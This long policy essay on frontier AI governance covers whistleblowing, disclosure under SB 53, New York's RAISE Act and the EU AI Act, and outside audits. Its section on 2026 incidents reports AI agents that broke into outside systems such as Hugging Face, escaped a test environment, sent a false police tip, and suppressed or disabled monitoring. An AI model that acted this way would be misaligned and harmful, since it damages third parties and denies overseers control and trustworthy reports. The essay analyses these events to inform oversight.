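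Surveys can reach people who never reported anything. In the 2013 National Business Ethics Survey, 41% of about 6,400 American workers said they had seen misconduct in the past year, and 63% of those had reported it, mostly inside the company. About a fifth of those who reported said they had suffered retaliation. That is far below the rate among the famous cases, probably because most of the misconduct was more ordinary. But when the same organisation repeated the question in 2020, 79% of those who reported said they had suffered retaliation. Such a large jump suggests the answers depend heavily on who takes part and how the survey describes retaliation.

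Even whistleblowers who win money can regret what they lost by coming forward. For a study published in 2010, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. Half had developed stress-related health problems, including panic attacks and insomnia. The median payment was about $3 million, yet most thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

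### What cash rewards change

Whistleblowers who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money recovered. Dyck and his co-authors tested the effect of these rewards by comparing health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees who expose fraud there have a better chance of being paid. Employees uncovered 41% of the health care frauds in the sample, against 14% of those in other industries. However, the sample included few health care cases, and the industry also differs from others in ways unrelated to rewards.

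Rewarded reports can also deter other fraud. Jetson Leder-Luis studied successful whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. He estimated that settlements of $1.9 billion led to savings of about $19 billion, because health care providers stopped billing for the kinds of treatment at issue.

AI proposals usually cite the SEC's whistleblower programme as their model. It pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when someone's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) give the most recent figures, and Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) gives the earlier totals.

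| Year to 30 September | Tips | People rewarded | Total awarded | Average award | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million | 784 |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million | 348 |

Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thinks the agency has become stingier but remains committed to the programme. The averages are also misleading because few people receive large sums. By August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded that year, according to Wang. Awards also depend on what the government collects. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with substantially advancing an investigation but paid nothing because it had not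 yet collected any money. With fewer enforcement actions, future whistleblowers will have fewer chances of an award.

Neither SB 53 nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers rewards, and adding the SEC's reward formula to SB 53 would achieve little. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not exceed the SEC's threshold for rewards. Even without that threshold, the largest possible reward for one violation would be $300,000, or about half a year's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. Beri and Baker recommend fines large enough to offset what a company gains by breaking the law, and a higher percentage than the SEC pays if the fines alone don't provide enough incentive. They would keep every reward below the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation and share the profit.

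Some critics worry that rewards will drive out the moral motives that seem to matter to most whistleblowers. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found little sign of this in a laboratory experiment published in 2020, where rewards significantly increased reporting. Beri and Baker describe the wider experimental evidence as conflicting, but still think rewards are worth it. That seems right for violations that carry a fine. But a reward set as a percentage of a fine gives nothing to an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, which is the kind of report that is least protected.

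### Whether officials would understand

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud shows how a clear report can fail. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst and one of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, worked out that Madoff's reported returns were impossible and sent the SEC detailed warnings over several years. In 2005 he listed about thirty warning signs. The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had never carried out a competent investigation. The fraud continued until Madoff confessed in December 2008. The SEC specialises in finance, whereas a state office that receives a report about an AI model's biology test may have no comparable expertise.

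AI employees seem to expect this problem. Nobody who answered the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey had much confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it. But Ganz and Koch, who report the result, do not say how many people answered or how the Initiative found them. If ten randomly chosen employees had all answered this way, the true share of frontier staff who share this doubt could still be as low as 74%, whereas if a hundred had, it could not plausibly be much below 97%.

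The respondents were probably not a random sample, because the Initiative helps people who want to raise concerns and so may have reached unusually worried employees. The survey is good evidence that some insiders distrust the government's competence, but not of how common that distrust is. Its question also combined doubt about officials' understanding with doubt about their willingness to act, so the answers don't separate the two. Ganz and Koch suggest that if the US has no expert office, American employees may take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened its own whistleblowing channel.

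### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, used none of these channels. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views.

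Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing for the company, which some people suspect is behind AI researchers' talk of extinction.

He warned about where the industry was heading and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety, but feared that the pressure to race would lead developers to cut corners. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Whistleblower law offered him little because he alleged no violation of SB 53 and described no particular model that might soon cause a catastrophe. The law also wouldn't have protected a post on X. He needed the freedom to criticise a former employer, which depends mostly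 on the terms of an exit agreement.

The post drew a broader response from lawmakers than earlier warnings by AI staff had, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, asked for a special session on AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But Congress was already under pressure over the hack of Hugging Face, and two senators wrote to OpenAI that week about its agents' behaviour rather than Coxon's claims, so it is hard to say how much he added to that pressure.

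Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon didn't explain what anyone should do, although in interviews after the post Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. More seriously, he gave investigators nothing to check. A statement that the whole industry is reckless can persuade a legislator to write a law, but an attorney general can't enforce SB 53 without a document, a date or a test result.

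### A disputed dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI told her it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she raised.

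Nobody has proved that the dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues emphasise that it came within weeks of her objections. That timing is suggestive, but it would also fit a genuine complaint from a colleague that happened to arrive then. More useful evidence would include the date of the complaint, what OpenAI's investigators found, and how the company had handled similar complaints about people who hadn't challenged a product.

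She might have had trouble using whistleblower law even with good evidence. Sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would have needed reasonable cause to think that OpenAI was breaking a law. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to other staff. This is true whichever account is correct, because her former colleagues can't tell which one is right either.

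### Seven AI cases compared

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said OpenAI fired him in April 2024 partly because he had sent board members a memo about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal and accused him of leaking information. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and posted a letter warning of "a whole series of interconnected crises" (Northeast Herald, *'World in peril': Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits*, 2026).

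| Case | Channel | Legal protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Memo to OpenAI's board | Only if he suspected a violation of law | Dismissal; the reason is in dispute |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, then the press | Very little | OpenAI dropped the terms within a week of the first press report |
| Complaint about OpenAI's contracts, 2024 | Confidential report to the SEC | Strong | No confirmed investigation when the complaint became public |
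| Beiermeister, 2026 | Objections inside OpenAI | Uncertain | Dismissal; the reason is in dispute |
| Sharma, 2026 | Public resignation letter | None needed against dismissal | Wide discussion online |
| Coxon, 2026 | Public posts and interviews after resigning | None needed against dismissal | Calls for legislation |
| Three OpenAI researchers, autumn 2026 | Warnings inside the company about new model designs | Possible under SB 53, if they were covered employees and thought the risk catastrophic | Dismissal; the reason is in dispute |

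Among the cases that became public, the quickest concrete change followed press coverage, and the best-protected report produced no visible result. If a tester at Google persuaded a manager to delay a release last year, probably nobody outside the company knows. Confidential investigations also stay secret until an agency brings a case. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that official channels fail. It is somewhat better evidence that employees choosing between the attorney general and a journalist have little public proof that official channels work, though they can see what press coverage achieved.

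### Objections to encouraging more reports

Stronger protection and rewards would bring in mistaken and malicious reports along with good ones. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in its 2025 financial year. AI may add to the load. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblowers' lawyers see AI producing a surge of tips, some of which may lead to compelling cases. In a laboratory experiment published in 2020, Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider found that protecting anyone who claimed to believe wrongdoing had occurred increased both true and false reports. The false reports made participants playing prosecutors less willing to investigate. Requiring some factual basis for protection reduced the problem.

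Beri and Baker reply that a false report does little harm unless it leads to a penalty, but this understates the cost of sorting good reports from bad ones. SB 53's requirement of reasonable cause should help, and an office can close a report without accusing anyone. The SEC can also bar people who repeatedly file frivolous award claims. But a small AI office would still need expensive experts to tell a serious biological test result from a misunderstood one.

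Leaks are a more serious worry at a company whose files could help someone build a weapon or copy a model. But employees who distrust the reporting channel are probably more likely to leak, because their remaining option is to go public. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes among six ways to check compliance with AI rules. They think such programmes would be relatively simple to start but might not work against a group of loyal insiders. The secure government office that LawAI proposes would be a domestic version of this idea.

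Managers might also stop speaking frankly if any colleague could earn money by reporting them. They could write less down or share alarming results with fewer people, which would make dangers harder to notice. To discourage employees from bypassing their managers, the SEC treats the use of internal reporting systems as a reason for a larger award. It also reduces awards when someone waits unreasonably long to report, so that employees don't let a violation grow first. It did this eight times in its 2025 financial year.

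Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that internal reporting helps. In a 2020 paper, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at American companies. They found that companies whose staff used the reporting system more had fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements over the next three years. The system may not be the only cause, since well-run companies may simply encourage more reports. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent reporting is a sign of a company in trouble.

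### Data that would show whether protection works

California's annual accounts of employees' reports, which begin in 2027, will be hard to interpret if they give only the number of reports. A rise from five to twenty could mean that models had become more dangerous, that employees felt safer coming forward, or that more of them had heard of the law. It would help if the state also published how long it took to reply, how many reports its experts found credible, and how many led a company to change something.

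An independent body could survey staff every year, including contractors and people in roles that SB 53 doesn't cover. It would ask whether they had seen a danger worth reporting, whether they reported it, and what happened next. It would have to publish its response rate and keep its questions the same, so that changes in the results reflected changes at the companies. If covered employees became more willing to report while contractors did not, legal protection would be a plausible explanation.

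Investigators could also work backwards from each critical safety incident to find out who knew of the danger beforehand and whether they told anyone. Outside evaluations would allow a version of the Arthur Andersen test. If evaluators with access to a company's records found ten serious problems, and employees had already reported three of them to a manager or the state, the reporting rate would be about 30% for problems the evaluators could see. If that rate rose after a state strengthened its law, but didn't rise at companies elsewhere, that would be the best evidence yet that protection helps reveal dangers.

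## What disclosure laws require, and whether they change conduct

If no employee comes forward, the state has to rely on what developers must disclose about themselves. California's SB 53 has required such disclosures since 1 January 2026.

### One model under SB 53

A large developer must have a published safety framework and review it at least once a year. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten topics the framework has to cover. Four concern the danger itself: capability thresholds, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches one, the review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight. The other six are outside assessors, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, and how the company updates the framework.

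From April, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

The July release triggers the transparency report. Every frontier developer must publish basic information, including the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Giving testers access to the model in June would not have counted as a release. An upgrade in September requires a new report only if it is a "substantially modified" version, and its framework explains how the developer decides that.

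The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports.

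The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to all frontier developers, and for large developers it also covers statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The clause that sets fines, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity, covers only large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million therefore has to report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

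| Information | What the public sees | What officials see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency report | The published text, with redactions | The same, unless they investigate |
| Redacted passages | Usually a description of each redaction and the reason for it | The full text, if they investigate; the company must keep it for five years |
| Full test results and logs | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish | Nothing, unless they investigate |
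| Summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know |
| Incident reports | Anonymised totals each year, from 2027 | The full report, which they may pass to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies |

A company may redact trade secrets and anything else it needs to withhold to protect public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, or to comply with another law. Nobody has to approve a redaction before publication.

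### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely tracks SB 53. The amendments replaced a test based on the cost of computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

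MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, but dropped earlier provisions on outside audits and whistleblowers. New York will also have a specialised regulator, whereas California gave the equivalent work to an agency that mostly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The law firm Davis Polk describes a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act, funded by assessments on large developers.

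The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold, and it does so regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They may sign the Code of Practice, which explains these duties in more detail, as a way to show compliance. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only when, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

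| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Above 10^25 operations, for models on the EU market |
| For the public | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report | Summaries, where necessary |
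| For officials only | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Full framework; full model report; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours in most cases | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
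| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

European officials are thus entitled to much more information than Californian officials, though the European public may get less than the Californian public. The fines differ even more. The EU could fine a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million.

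### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered, or tried to enter, a series of outside computer systems. Four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, sued five developers over such events in November. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), collects many of the press reports. The main dates are these:

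| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When and how the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: hack of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had raised the alarm | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| OpenAI: non-public data on Australian government websites | June | Unclear | Press reports on 23 September |
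| OpenAI: websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau | Summer | In a later review of its models' activity | OpenAI disclosed it in late September |
| Anthropic: entry into three outside organisations | From April | Unclear | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police about a murder | Unclear | Unclear | Press reports citing officials on 12 October |
| Anthropic: Georgia vote data behind a paywall | Unclear | Unclear | Press reports on 25 October |

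The July dates for OpenAI come from its own technical report and from the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anadolu Agency's July report on the three breaches dates the first Anthropic test to April. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* places the Australian incident in June. None of the six has a clear public date for when the developer first notified a public authority. There also appears to be no dated public account of a comparable intrusion by a Google or Meta model. Their models may have behaved better, or the companies may have watched them less closely or disclosed less. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that "every major AI lab" had identified the problem.

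OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing the attack to its own agents, far faster than SB 53 would have required. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it entirely secret. The public did not learn of the Australian incident for about three months. Disclosure seems to come considerably faster when a victim notices the attack, which is a reason to worry about dangers that no victim would notice.

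SB 53 probably did not cover most of these events. Two of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve stolen model weights or loss of control, but only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in any of these events. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which most naturally means more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

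The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. It counts only if the model does so to subvert controls or monitoring and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies is arguable. The agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability, not a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI, but escaping a test environment isn't necessarily deception. The false police tip deceived the police, not Anthropic. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, concludes that the law missed the OpenAI attack, and reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls that a mistake.

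A less famous incident fits better. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this covertly in ordinary work and their behavior showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. Outsiders cannot know whether it filed a report, because the report would be confidential.

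In August, OpenAI asked California to fill part of the gap, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The company proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The emphasis on monitoring is right, because a deadline that begins at discovery does not start if the company never detects the incident. In July, OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack from the victim.

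The EU's Code might have worked better here. It gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, including a cyberattack, even if nobody is hurt. Based on when OpenAI says it found out, the deadline would have been about 25 July. The company could still have argued that the Act does not apply to research on models outside the EU market, but one of the two models in the test was already public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Any OpenAI report to the AI Office would also be confidential.

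### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine under SB 53, or of a lawsuit to collect one. The state had published no incident summaries, since the first are due from January 2027. The AI Office had announced no fines against developers of general-purpose models, and no formal information request to one appears to be public. Its powers to demand documents and impose fines were only four months old. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

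The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself at that level of capability. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. No public ruling has settled who was right. The dispute shows that the law lets outsiders compare a company's published promises with its published reports, but also that a company benefits when those promises are ambiguous and it can interpret them itself.

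California's first major case came from the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation by September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month. In a press release, California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, as L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.

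The lawsuit claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, an older statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Neither claim seeks the fines in SB 53 itself. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how securely it tested its models and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

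According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. No disclosure law had brought out the figure. Bonta got it only by investigating, and he alleges that OpenAI then refused to describe the incidents in detail and sent mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and would continue to engage constructively with his office. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

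Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, an order to change OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts can count many more violations under this law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants, counting individual misleading communications as violations. Penalties under an old consumer law could therefore be much larger than those under SB 53.

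Part of Bonta's evidence is OpenAI's own publications, including its October report on disabled monitoring, so a lawyer at a rival might conclude that it is safer to publish less. SB 53 requires large developers to address all ten topics, but they can still make their answers vaguer. Aviation regulators encourage disclosure by usually waiving the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential system within ten days. A similar rule for AI incidents would probably bring in more reports, provided that it did not excuse the harm or a failure to monitor.

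### What older disclosure schemes achieved

AI disclosure laws are too new for studies of their effects, but economists have studied similar duties in other industries for decades.

The best-known example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after the Bhopal disaster. It requires large American plants to publish their yearly releases of listed chemicals. When the first figures came out in June 1989, the companies' share prices fell. James Hamilton estimated the average loss at $4.1 million per company on the first day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

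Reported releases fell by nearly half in the first decade or so, and supporters of disclosure often cite this decline. It is hard to tell how much of it disclosure caused, because almost every large plant began reporting at once, which left no control group, and other environmental laws tightened over the same years. Plants also have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount, so some dropped below the threshold and stopped reporting while still polluting. Lori Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. In a 2006 paper, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that reported drops did not always match the measured ones. The figures for lead and nitric acid looked particularly doubtful.

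Drinking water rules allow a cleaner comparison. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Larger suppliers must mail it, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared how violations changed in the two groups, using data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

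That is a large effect for a letter, especially since customers couldn't switch supplier. Complaints and local politics may have been enough to cause it. The suppliers also had to run tests that the government prescribed, so they couldn't hide a problem by changing how it was defined. Even so, some seemed to find a way around the rules. Large suppliers broke the rule on bacteria if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive, and a 2009 paper by Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found that some seemed to take extra samples after a bad result to bring the percentage down.

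Disclosure can change conduct even when the information isn't new, depending on who receives it and in what form. A 2010 law required listed mining companies to include their safety violations in their financial reports, though the same records were already on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with those of companies that did not have to file such reports. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, but productivity also fell slightly. Investors, or executives worried about them, apparently took the records more seriously in a financial report than in a database.

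Naming offenders can also affect other companies. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases about penalties above a cut-off, which let Matthew Johnson compare the effects of penalties just above and just below it. In a 2020 paper, he estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. This finding weakens the case for California's plan to publish only anonymised totals, which would give other developers some idea of what went wrong but no reason to fear being named.

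Two other cases are less encouraging. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals then operated on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and a famous study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the case with better data and found no convincing effect. An earlier salmonella outbreak had distorted the original study's comparison.

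### When a company would rather change the report

A company with an alarming test result has three options. It can fix the problem, at a cost F. It can publish the result, release the model and accept the reaction, at a cost R. Or it can keep the result out of the report by narrowing the test, reclassifying the finding or describing it vaguely, at an expected cost G. It will fix the problem only if F is smaller than both R and G.

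For the company in the invented pathogen case, F is the $200 million it would lose by delaying the release. Suppose that honest publication would cost it $300 million in lost business, so R is larger than F. If a vague report has a 30% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the same $300 million plus SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, then

G = 0.3 × $301 million ≈ $90 million.

The vague report is the cheapest option. Fixing the problem would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure exceeded about 66%. If the fine were $600 million, as it could be under EU law for a company with about $20 billion in revenue, that threshold would fall to 22%.

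If few customers care about a danger to strangers, R may be only $50 million. The company then has no need to be vague. It can publish the result accurately and release the model anyway, so a higher fine for misleading statements would make no difference. As with the developer with the weak framework, disclosure alone can't solve this problem.

The older schemes mostly fit this account. Prescribed tests made it harder for water suppliers to hide a problem, and the reports went to people who drank the water. Chemical plants could lower their reported figures without polluting less, and surgeons could improve theirs by choosing which patients to treat. SB 53 is more like the chemical and surgical schemes. Each developer picks its own tests and thresholds, so a reader can't rank two models by biological risk the way a resident can compare two water reports. But developers must explain changes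 to their frameworks, which makes it somewhat harder to weaken a threshold just before a bad result would cross it.

Investors may be the most effective audience for disclosures, because they have money at stake and securities law pushes companies to warn them of risks. In its application to list its shares, quoted in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. But this warning is much less specific than the disclosures in the mining study, which were counts of violations at named mines. A general warning of catastrophe mainly protects a company from later lawsuits, and there is little reason to expect it to change how anyone tests a model.

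### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the nearest thing to a long-running measure of what AI developers publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a developer builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 the year before to 31, and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

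The revised indicators may explain some of the falls in scores, but an 81-point difference between companies in the same year is hard to explain except by the companies' own choices about what to disclose. IBM, which scored highest, sells mainly to businesses that ask detailed questions before they buy. This fits the idea that disclosure depends on having readers who can refuse to buy the product.

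SB 53 came into force a few weeks later, so the 2025 scores are a useful baseline. If the law works, the next edition should show large developers publishing more about catastrophic risk and safeguards, with no similar rise on subjects that no law covers. Even a clear result would only be about what companies publish, and a developer could raise its score considerably without making any model safer.

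### Separating better conduct from better reports

California's first incident summary will be an early test of SB 53's definitions. If it shows only two or three incidents across the industry, either almost all of the 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI were minor, or the law's definition excludes most of what officials want to know. Bonta could help settle which is true by asking the court to let him publish a list of the OpenAI incidents, giving the date and severity of each and whether the company thought it was reportable.

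Counting reports won't show whether conduct has improved, because a company that monitors its agents better will find more incidents. A better measure would be the number of serious incidents per million hours of agent activity, with evaluators searching a random sample of the logs for any the company missed. If the rate fell and the evaluators found few missed incidents, the company would have become safer, but if they found as many incidents as before, it would just be reporting fewer of them.

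New York's law takes effect in January 2027, which allows a rough comparison between incidents it covers and incidents that no state law covers. Researchers could record how long large developers take to publish each kind, and what they fix afterwards, for a year before and a year after that date. Faster reports would be expected, since the law requires them. Stronger evidence that the law changes conduct would be internal records from the time showing that a developer delayed a release or added a safeguard because it would otherwise have had to publish the result.

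## What outside auditors can check, and whom they answer to

Outsiders can read a developer's internal records only if the company or the law allows it. Those who get access are usually called auditors, a word that covers three different jobs: testing a model, checking that a company follows its own safety framework, and judging whether that framework is good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls the second job a compliance review and the third an adequacy review.

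| Task | Access needed | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a released model | The public interface | The model can do something dangerous, or the testers failed to make it do so |
| Testing an unreleased model | The internal model, preferably with its safeguards switched off | The same, but in time to affect the release |
| Compliance review | Records such as test logs and release memos; interviews with staff | The company did or didn't do what its framework promised |
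| Adequacy review | All of the above, plus independent experts on the danger | The promised safeguards would or wouldn't keep the risk acceptably low |

In the invented pathogen case, an outside tester with access to the internal model could have found the dangerous ability before release. A compliance reviewer with access to the test logs would have found that the executives broke their promise. But the company that wrote a weak framework would have passed its compliance review because it did everything it had promised, and only an adequacy reviewer would have objected to the threshold.

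Tests can show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe. If a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, testers who make 100 independent attempts have a 37% chance of missing it. Auditors have the most difficulty judging whether safeguards are adequate, because experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards work.

### A compliance review from start to finish

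The company first chooses a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm and find that none is strong in every area. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the paper came out. Consultancies, security auditors, specialist AI auditors and law firms each have gaps too. Legal privilege can keep a law firm's findings confidential, which probably helps the company more than the public. The paper's middle option pairs a Big Four firm with an evaluation organisation, but this makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake.

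The reviewer then needs evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers:

- Structural evidence includes organisation charts, board minutes and published documents. In the invented case, it might show that a release committee existed.
- Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. The release memo would show that the executives had overruled the testers.
- Operational evidence includes staff interviews, message threads and meetings that the reviewer attends. The testers could explain what they had told the executives.
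- Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and the model itself. The reviewer could check whether the result really crossed the threshold.

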